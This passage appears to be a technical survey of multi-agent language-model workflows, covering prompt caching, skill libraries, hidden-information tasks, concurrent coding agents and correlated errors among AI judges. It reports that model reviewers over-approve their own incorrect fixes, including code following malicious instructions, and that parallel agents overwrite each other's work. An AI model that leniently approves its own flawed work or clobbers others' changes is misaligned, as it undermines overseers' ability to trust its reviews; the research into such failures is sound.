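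*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* calculates a higher cost for separate agents than for a single agent, but it assumes that separate calls can't share a cache. On modern servers they can. Common serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang reuse keys and values across requests from different agents, and *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) reports that, in favorable cases, a server finds over 90 percent of reusable text in its cache. A low cost is therefore not evidence that a system has only one agent.

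The server can reuse stored work only when prompts have an identical beginning, or prefix. As *KVCOMM* (2025) explains, the same sentence has different keys and values when different text comes before it, so one changed word near the start makes the stored keys and values for everything after it unusable. Role prompts usually come first, so calls for different roles can't share the stored work for the text that follows. Ma, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2026), in *MORTIS*, describe a fact-checking program with four kinds of call, all of which contain the same claim. Each call puts its own instructions before the claim, so the server has to process the claim again for each kind. In the programs they tested, 51 to 92 percent of the shared tokens missed the cache for this reason. Their system moves shared text to the front and also manages which stored text to keep, and it completed jobs 1.45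 times as fast on average as SGLang alone.

Caching complicates the claim that one agent gives the same behavior at a lower cost. The simulator in the proof changes the system message whenever it switches roles. That message normally comes first, so each change loses the cached history. The running conversation in the experiments keeps the cache by putting the role prompt last, but the model then no longer reads the same text as the original agents did. The proof and the full saving both hold only if the original agents already read the shared history first and their own instructions last.

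Running AFlow's HotpotQA workflow as one conversation cut the estimated cost of the test from $1.44 to $0.53. The researchers calculated what GPT-4o mini would cost with an ideal cache by counting each prompt in the final conversation once. A developer whose provider charges for resent text would pay more. In measured speed tests on Qwen-3 8B with the cache switched on, AFlow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 seconds with separate calls. OneFlow slowed from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds in one conversation and handled about 30 percent fewer problems per second.

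The researchers suggest replacing old turns with a summary when the history grows too long, and say that the proposition would still apply. That would be true only if the separate agents received the same summary. The summary would also change the prefix, so less of the input could be served from the cache. *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that resend their whole conversation at every step, where 98.1 percent of the input had already been processed in the previous call. When programs condensed the early history, the share of input served from the cache fell from 96.5 percent to between 51 and 61 percent on one type of graphics card.

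Caching can change a model's answers slightly, although it is mathematically equivalent to recomputing everything. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three small open models with and without a cache at 16-bit precision, always picking the most likely token. The two versions eventually produced different text in every case. At 32-bit precision, the differences disappeared. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports similar differences between two 16-bit number formats. So even if a simulator sends the same text and uses a fixed rule to pick tokens, its transcript may not match the original word for word.

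### Replacing a team with one agent that has skills

Xiaoxiao Li's *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* goes further and replaces the separate calls with a single one. Each agent becomes a skill, which consists of a short description, instructions and sometimes a tool. A "compiler" model breaks each role prompt into separate abilities and decides which ones need a tool. It then turns the connections between agents into formatting instructions, so that each skill's output suits the next skill.

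Li's paper states that one model can preserve the team's behavior exactly if and only if the agents' exchanges can be put in sequence without losing information, all agents work from a shared history without private state, and they all use the same model. According to Li, pipelines, writer-critic loops and routers that assign work to specialists meet these conditions, while debates, parallel sampling and agents with hidden information do not.

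The classification of debates is hard to reconcile with the conditions. Two debaters who share a model and a full history, and who take turns, appear to meet all three. Li objects that the debaters have opposing goals, but those goals are in the role prompts, and a program can call one model with each prompt in turn. Parallel sampling is a clearer case because a model that writes five answers in one reply can read the first while writing the second, so the answers are no longer separate samples. Five separate calls to the same model, however, would reproduce the original exactly. Parallel sampling therefore requires separate contexts but not a second model.

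Li tested three teams built on GPT-4o mini against single-call versions. With a single call, accuracy went from 94 to 92 percent on GSM8K and from 84 to 88 percent on HotpotQA, and stayed at 100 percent on HumanEval. The single call used 54 percent fewer tokens and took half as long on average. The perfect HumanEval scores mean little, because Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it solved the problem. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that 89.1 percent of single replies from the same model passed the benchmark's tests. Two systems can also both score 92 percent and fail on different questions, so similar accuracy is much weaker than Li's formal definition of a faithful conversion, which requires every possible output to keep its probability.

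If similar scores are enough, a developer doesn't have to write out the roles. In *One Model, Many Minds*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that combines several roles, such as mathematician and skeptic, into one adjustment to the model's internal activity. Llama 3.1 8B with the add-on averaged 69.3 percent on five benchmarks, the same as the best of four multi-agent methods. Qwen3 8B with the add-on averaged 71.5 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for the best multi-agent method. The single model used about a twentieth of the tokens. But the add-on had the benefit of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging the roles.

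### When there are too many skills

Li's three teams needed only three or four skills each. A larger team would leave the single agent with a longer list to choose from, and Li tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could pick the right skill from artificial libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to 20 skills and fell to about 20 percent at 200. Li fitted the results with the formula

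accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ),

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o mini, κ was about 92 and γ was 1.72. Li describes the result as a "phase transition", but the fitted curve is fairly gradual. It gives about 90 percent at 20 skills, 72 percent at 50, 45 percent at 100 and 20 percent at 200.

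Similarity between skills caused much of the error in choosing them. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percent. Some of these errors might be harmless in practice. The paper's examples include "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", which all do the same thing, but only one counted as correct.

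Later experiments differ on how large a skill library has to be before performance declines. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the decline came between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30. The models usually failed by not using any skill, and less often by picking the wrong one. *SkillCoach* (2026) also reports that strong models became less reliable after fairly small additions to the library. The way skills are presented also affects performance. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested MiniMax M2.7 on simulated household tasks with 1,000 skills available. The model scored 47.9 with the full text of the skills in its context and 72.1 with compressed versions. There is probably no single number of skills at which one agent stops being able to replace a team.

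Li's remedy was to have the model choose a category first and then a skill within it. With 60 or more skills, this raised accuracy from about 45 to 84 percent for GPT-4o mini and from about 63 to 72 percent for GPT-4o. Li suggests that teams with specialized routers may therefore do better than one agent when the library is large. But the same model made both choices in this experiment, so the gain came from splitting the decision into two calls. A team has the same problem if its orchestrator must pick one of 100 specialists from a list of their descriptions.

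## What private information and simultaneous action change

When one model plays every role in a shared conversation, each role can read everything the others have written, and nothing changes while it composes its reply. This removes two common difficulties of teamwork, not knowing what the others know and not knowing what they are doing right now. Both can return, even with only one model, if the program gives the roles separate contexts or lets them work at the same time.

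### One writer for both characters

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, studied the effect of ignorance in simulated conversations between two people. They took 90 social situations and 40 fictional characters from Sotopia, an existing test of social skills. Each character has a background, a secret and a private goal, such as paying $80 for an antique chair on sale for $100. The researchers generated the conversations in three ways:

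- In SCRIPT mode, one model receives both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation in a single reply, in the third person.
- In AGENTS mode, each character has its own calls and its own context, which leaves out the other character's goal and secret. The two speak in turn, in the first person.
- MINDREADERS mode works like AGENTS mode, except that each context also contains the other character's goal and secret.

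Five pairs of characters for each situation gave 450 conversations per model and mode. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both long out of date. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. Across all situations, SCRIPT and MINDREADERS scored significantly higher than AGENTS.

The reason for the gap depended on whether the characters had the same goal. In one cooperative task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find someone they both know. MINDREADERS did about as well as SCRIPT, so seeing the other guest's list accounts for most of SCRIPT's advantage over AGENTS. On average, the mutual friend's name came up 13 percent of the way through the conversation in SCRIPT mode and 39 percent of the way through in AGENTS mode. In one script, a guest makes small talk and then asks whether the other guest knows Jacob, who is the mutual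 friend. An agent that couldn't see the other guest's list had to read out several names.

In a competitive task where a buyer and a seller bargain over a price, MINDREADERS scored significantly lower than SCRIPT. Knowing the buyer's limit doesn't give the seller a reason to accept it. In SCRIPT, a single writer can make both sides agree, and 94 percent of the scripts ended in a sale. Only 30 percent of the negotiations in AGENTS mode did, because the characters tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. The scripts' high scores are weak evidence of bargaining skill, since refusing a bad price is also part of bargaining.

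The researchers then tested whether a model could learn from the scripts. They had GPT-3.5 write scripts for 269 new situations, fine-tuned it on 1,252 of the resulting conversations and ran it in AGENTS mode. Human judges had found the scripts more natural than the wordy exchanges between agents, and the training closed that gap. It also raised the share of negotiations that ended in a sale from 30 to 93 percent, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a more agreeable style rather than better bargaining. The trained model barely improved at finding a mutual friend. It had learned to guess one name at a time, which works well only when the writer has seen both lists.

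Readers of a published simulation can't always tell which mode produced it. Park and colleagues published a well-known simulation of a small community in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues had to look through its code to find out that the first version generated conversations as scripts.

### Facts that help only when agents pool them

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a simple case in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only estimate a 50 percent chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. The agents could settle the question by sharing the types, but not by sharing these estimates. In a version of the task that added capacity and temperature limits, a formula that combined the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When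 a program passed on the specifications themselves, a model answered all 60 correctly. A vote among agents with different information can fail for the same reason, even if every agent judges its own evidence perfectly.

Hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists devised in the 1980s to study human groups, add a further difficulty because the facts that everyone has point to the wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose North Hill, East Town or West City as a refuge. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

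Each agent also has one fact of its own, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. Similarly, a third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

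Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1 percent of cases after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts scored 80.7 percent. A model's performance alone did not reliably predict its performance in a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 percent, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in groups than it did alone with all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups improved from 12.5 to 38.5 percent through discussion, while people who had every fact from the start scored 60.4 percent. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, while GPT-4.1 with every fact from the start scored 73.3 percent.

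To test whether the agents had kept their facts to themselves or had disclosed them and drawn the wrong conclusion, Li, Naito and Shirado had the program add everything each agent knew to its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The models could combine the facts but had not brought them up. In many conversations they had agreed early on an option supported by the facts they all held.

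Asking the agents to share everything helped only partly, bringing GPT-4.1 to 46.7 percent on the three original tasks. A short procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. This brought GPT-4.1 to 80.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7 percent on the 18 tasks. The improvement may be smaller on other tasks, because without any procedure Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 percent on the full benchmark but only 17.3 percent on these 18.

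The low scores also reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidates, and they kept the 57 that it could usually solve with all the facts and usually couldn't with only some of them. The benchmark shows that this kind of failure exists and what causes it, but not how often it would occur in ordinary work. Giving one agent all the facts isn't always a realistic alternative either. If the facts belong to different companies, someone must first persuade the companies to release them.

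Agents can fail even after they receive the information they need. Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code, and it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it was right every time. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), where each agent holds part of the data for a calculation, agents found suitable communication patterns but still failed to calculate the correct result.

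GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, and newer models may volunteer more information. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) covers 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a test where each agent had to predict its own mathematical functions. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but did not ask the agents to use it, and the main finding is that frontier agents communicate voluntarily. This is encouraging, but to solve a hidden profile, an agent must also realize that the others may not know a fact it takes for granted.

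### A critic that has read the author's reasoning

A reviewer can benefit from not seeing the author's reasoning. If its context includes a confident argument that a function doesn't need to check its input, its review may well repeat that argument. A reviewer that sees only the finished function has to judge it without the argument. But the author's reasoning also explains what the work is for and which alternatives the author rejected, so a reviewer without it may raise pointless objections, including to something the user asked for.

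Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect of a related difference, where the work appears in the conversation. They had models fix faults in real software and rate each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness. The models gave the rating in the same reply, in their next turn, or in a new context where the fix appeared in the user's message. The researchers then ran tests to see which fixes worked.

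The study measured the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. Ratings in a new context scored 0.99, compared with 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. The models were too generous mainly toward their own incorrect fixes, which a reviewer is supposed to catch. In one test with code that followed malicious instructions, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own earlier work.

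Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and allowing more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias was much weaker for code by other models or people, even when the program presented that code as the model's own earlier turn. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work.

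These results favor the separate calls in Microsoft's workflow, where the reviewer receives the code in a user message. In a running conversation, the reviewer's role prompt would come after a draft that appears as the model's own turn, and that arrangement produced the poorer ratings. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the author's reasoning does by itself, because the researchers varied where the work appeared, not how much reasoning surrounded it.

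In Song's small experiment with planted errors, a reviewer with a fresh context scored 28.6 percent when it saw only the finished work and 23.8 percent when it also saw the original request. The difference just missed statistical significance. A fresh context looks like a sensible default for reviewing code, but the evidence for withholding the request from the reviewer is weak.

### What a fixed order of turns hides

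*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of two coding agents that change the same program. The program starts with one function that reads a product's price from a database and another that updates the price. A user asks agent A to make reading faster. A adds a cache of recently read prices and changes the update function to remove the old price from the cache. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once. B started from the original file, which has no cache, so the new function writes only to the database.

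Each change passes its tests, and Git, the program most developers use to combine changes, merges them without reporting a conflict. Suppose a customer looks up a product that costs $100, and the price goes into the cache. If the shop then uses B's function to lower the price to $80, the next customer still sees the cached price of $100.

B acted on a view of the file that was accurate when B read it but out of date by the time the two changes came together. If the agents had taken turns, B would have opened the file after A had finished and could have seen the cache. A program could produce the same fault without two computers running at once, by calling one model for a single step of A's work and then a single step of B's. The fault comes from the gap between reading and acting, which doesn't exist in a workflow where each agent finishes before the next one starts.

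Small changes to the example produce other failures. If both agents rewrite the same lines of the update function, Git reports a conflict and someone has to resolve it. If they work in one shared folder, the later save may overwrite the earlier one. Both agents might notice that the program accepts negative prices and each write its own check, duplicating work. Or A might wait to see B's function before designing the cache while B waits for the cache, a deadlock in which neither would ever finish. Epoch AI mentions separate working copies of the code as a workaround. These prevent overwriting, but agents can still work from outdated code and make conflicting changes, and these problems surface only when someone merges the copies.

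### Two agents in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same software at the same time. Each agent has its own working copy and sees only its own assignment, but can message the other. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the merged code met both assignments in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

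Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly improve any model's success rate. The agents were better at agreeing on who would edit which lines than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided the lines but never discussed the values their code would use, and the result failed. When Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand, the most common cause, at 42 percent, was that one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other had carried on as if it hadn't. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 30.0 percent with four.

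*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of information and timing more clearly. Its benchmark pairs requests that two developers might make without consulting each other. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together. One agent might write a function that returns a list when the other agent's code expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that clash if simply combined, although a joint solution exists.

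The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Cost is a weighted count of tokens, relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
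| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

A single hand-off recovered much of the loss with almost no extra overhead, although the second agent saw only the first agent's code and not the request behind it. But agents who take turns must wait for one another, which soon becomes impractical in a large organization. The second agent also substantially overwrote the first agent's work in 23 percent of hand-offs on contradictory tasks, and overwriting became more common when agents could see the edit history. Agents often treated the earlier changes as failed attempts at their own task.

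In the last row, the agents still worked at the same time, but each knew the other's request. They did almost as well as a single agent, which suggests that not knowing the other's request did more harm than working simultaneously. However, the prompt also told these agents to solve both problems together, and in 15 percent of conversations one agent did everything while the other withdrew, so part of the improvement came from returning to a single agent.

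The agents' messages usually concerned the right piece of code, but many came too late to help. About a third went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a good design and then failed because each agent left the merging to the other. This resembles a deadlock, except that both agents had finished instead of waiting for each other.

When two agents worked simultaneously on contradictory tasks, 58 percent of their failures involved changes that each passed their own tests but could not be combined successfully. A single agent's failures were nearly all ordinary programming mistakes. Agents that program better would not necessarily avoid the first kind of failure. When Mediratta and colleagues let each of two unaware agents check its work against the tests for its own request, the pair succeeded on 38 percent of contradictory tasks,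 while one agent with all the tests succeeded on 98 percent. Six combinations of coding tools and open models showed a similar gap between one agent and two simultaneous ones.

### How common the conflicts are

Mediratta and colleagues selected tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. Xia and colleagues found that failure rates depended heavily on which tasks were used. They wrote tasks in which one change altered a function that an agent's new code relied on, and the combined code failed in 97 percent of GPT-5.5's runs. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented the failure in 82 percent of all runs. They also had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a tool for building websites, and only 1 of 834 runs produced a failure that neither change had caused alone. Xia and colleagues suggest that human developers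 had made these changes compatible before accepting them. If so, the rate for unreviewed work could lie anywhere between 1 in 834 and 97 percent.

Agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, often have the opportunity to conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4 percent of the changes agents proposed overlapped in time with other proposals. In test merges of 747 pairs, Git found conflicting text in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 percent of pairs from different products. The cause of the difference is unclear, because the products differ in more than their models.

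Giving each agent its own files doesn't prevent all such conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 715 pairs, 47.3 percent of the text conflicts arose between agents that had edited entirely different files. An agent's branch, its separate line of development, can also carry earlier changes that the agent did not make, and those can conflict. Text conflicts are visible, but the pricing fault in Xia and colleagues' example would not appear in either count.

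### Parallel subagents with one plan

Parallel subagents can help or hurt a coding tool's performance, even though having one agent assign all the work should make coordination easier. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compares Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code with and without parallel subagents, on 354 tasks each. On LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks, Claude Code solved six of 28 tasks with subagents and two without. Codex solved one more with subagents, and Kimi Code solved the same number. On the small repairs in SWE-bench Verified, subagents reduced Claude Code's success rate from 83 to 59 percent and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59 percent, while Codex stayed at 71 percent.

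Working in parallel rarely saved time. Average running time increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark, and the tools used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens. In one 40-minute task, Kimi Code spent 17.5 minutes preparing, then started 20 subagents, assuming they could run for two hours, and waited for all of them to finish. When time ran out, 18 were still working, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

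Uncoordinated changes to the same files made up 26.5 percent of the coordination failures that the researchers identified. Agents with separate contexts can still interfere with one another if they share a disk. In one run of Claude Code, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their tests, and one of them continued with the other's files without detecting the change.

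Li, Li and colleagues also examined 131 cases in which parallel work gave a better or faster result. They chose these cases for their outcomes and ran each task only once per setting, so some of the gains may be chance, but the logs show how subagents could help. Kimi Code rebuilt a text-extraction program in 468 seconds instead of 734 by having eight subagents handle supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm. In a set of security exercises, a Codex subagent found a mathematical requirement of a digital signature scheme while the main agent worked on the rest. The main agent used the finding to correct its solution, which passed every check, whereas Codex without subagents failed the task.

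## Why copies of one model make the same mistakes

Reviewers that run on the same weights have the same weak points, even when separate contexts keep them from seeing each other's reasoning. Suppose a developer sends a piece of code to five copies of a model in separate calls, and all five approve it. Those approvals are much better evidence than a single one only if the copies rarely overlook the same bugs. Copies of a model are independent in only one of the two statistical senses of the word.

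### Independent on one question, correlated across many

For any one question, the program draws each reply separately from the same probabilities. Someone who knew that the model answers this question correctly 40 percent of the time would learn nothing about the second reply from seeing the first. As long as the calls stay separate, the replies are conditionally independent, which means they are independent given the question and the weights.

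Usually nobody knows the 40 percent figure. If the first reply to a randomly chosen question is wrong, the question is probably hard for this model, so the second reply is more likely to be wrong too. The replies therefore lack marginal independence, which is independence across the whole set of questions.

The size of the correlation follows from how much the model's accuracy varies. Let a be the probability that one reply to a given question is right, and let p be the average of a over all questions. Two separate replies to the same question are both right with probability a², so over the whole set both are right with a probability equal to the average of a². If the replies were also independent across questions, this would be p². The difference between the two, the average of a² minus p², is the variance of a. A single reply, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance p(1 − p). Dividing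 one by the other gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(a) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation is zero only if the model is equally accurate on every question. At temperature zero, the model gives nearly the same reply each time, so a is close to 0 or 1 for each question and ρ is close to 1.

On a test with two possible answers per question, a model's accuracy might be 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the rest. A single reply is then right 65 percent of the time. Both accuracies lie 0.25 from the average, so the variance is 0.0625, and ρ = 0.0625 / 0.2275 ≈ 0.27. Two copies are both wrong on 18.5 percent of questions, compared with 12.25 percent if their errors were unrelated. The table shows the results when the copies vote. Its last column is for voters with the same 65 percent accuracy but unrelated errors.

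| Voters | Copies: easy half | Copies: hard half | Copies: all questions | Unrelated voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 66% | 72% |
| 9 | 100% | 27% | 63% | 83% |
| 21 | 100% | 17% | 59% | 92% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 100% |

On a hard question, each copy has a 60 percent chance of choosing the wrong answer, so adding copies to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Three copies do slightly better than one overall, but nine do worse, and the accuracy of a very large vote approaches 50 percent. The last column illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, if each voter is right more than half the time. The copies don't meet that condition on hard questions, although they are right more than half the time on average.

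Self-consistency takes the most common of several separate answers from one model. When a question has more than two possible answers, this method can succeed even if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. If most of the wrong answers are the same, the method fails as it does in the table.

### The effective number of votes

A common way to express the overlap is to ask how many unrelated voters would carry as much information as the panel. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among k voters as p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n unrelated voters, it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, a formula that comes from survey sampling:

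n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 every vote counts in full, and with ρ = 1 the whole panel counts as one voter. However large the panel becomes, the result stays below 1/ρ, so the copies in the example could never be worth more than about 3.6 votes. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of a single evaluator's. The panel's scores therefore look much steadier than one evaluator's but are almost as biased.

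The formula assumes that all voters are about equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. It also measures variation in the share of correct votes, not the accuracy of the majority. In the example, the 21 copies count as 3.2 votes, but their majority is right only 59 percent of the time, while a majority of three independent voters would be right 72 percent of the time.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) explains that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a majority is right, even with three voters, because that also depends on how often all three are right together. Zhang's model assumes that accuracy varies smoothly from question to question, following a beta distribution. Under this model, with the same average accuracy of 65 percent and the same ρ of 0.27, a very large vote would be right about 72 percent of the time instead of 50. The effective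 number is a useful warning that a panel adds less evidence than its size suggests, but it does not predict how often the panel will be right.

### What two panels of judges were worth

Developers often have language models grade other models' work, and some use several judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each pair was the most common label among 100 people.

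The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

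The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual weaknesses but no further tendency to fail together, and their vote was right about 94 percent of the time. Weighting the real votes by each judge's accuracy raised accuracy only to 72.2 percent. Extra judges also helped little, since five of the nine already provided 1.96 effective votes on average.

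*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges used at Amazon to check 12,726 product descriptions. For example, a judge might read that a laptop stand has a silver finish and decide whether the listed color was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The panel used one model from each of seven families, and each model ran with three different prompts. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges that shared a model and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

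| Panel and task | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, more sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
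| Scarinci and colleagues, product facts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

The two panels have similar effective numbers, but the Amazon panel beat its best member by three points, while Kohli's panel usually lost to its best member. Part of the Amazon panel's lead may come from the answer key. For 88.9 percent of the products, the key was a computer-generated label that the researchers accepted because the panel agreed with it. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned only 12, so the key probably added little to the lead.

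The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to Kohli's panel. A developer can identify the best judge only with an answer key, and on the first task some of the nine judges were right less than 65 percent of the time. Using a panel at least avoids the risk of relying on one of those judges alone.

### Different models share mistakes too

Most of the correlation in Kohli's panel was between models from different developers. Two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven counted as 1.93 votes.

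*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random picks. Random picking is a low baseline, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers. Even so, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both failed.

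Shared wrong answers are especially harmful to voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent.

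Two studies report even higher correlations, but both figures should be interpreted with care. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome is subtracted from all three models' forecasts, and this alone makes their errors similar. For example, the errors of two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have a correlation of 1. However, the three models did share a bias toward overestimating the chance that an event would happen.

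Zhang recorded daily recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks from February to November 2026. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three together count as 1.03 independent votes. But in calm markets, when all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all said to buy it 97 percent of the time. Models that recommend buying nearly everything are right when prices rise and wrong when prices fall, so the correlation mostly reflects this shared habit. The habit makes a second opinion as unhelpful to an investor as a shared misunderstanding of a company would.

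Copies of one model make the same mistakes because their identical weights give them the same chance of success on each question. The causes are less certain when different models share errors. Spiro suggests that developers train their models on much of the same web text, use similar feedback from people and build on the same basic design. Spiro did not test how much each factor contributes. In the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. More reasoning may not help. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, their mean correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456.

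### When the answer key is at fault

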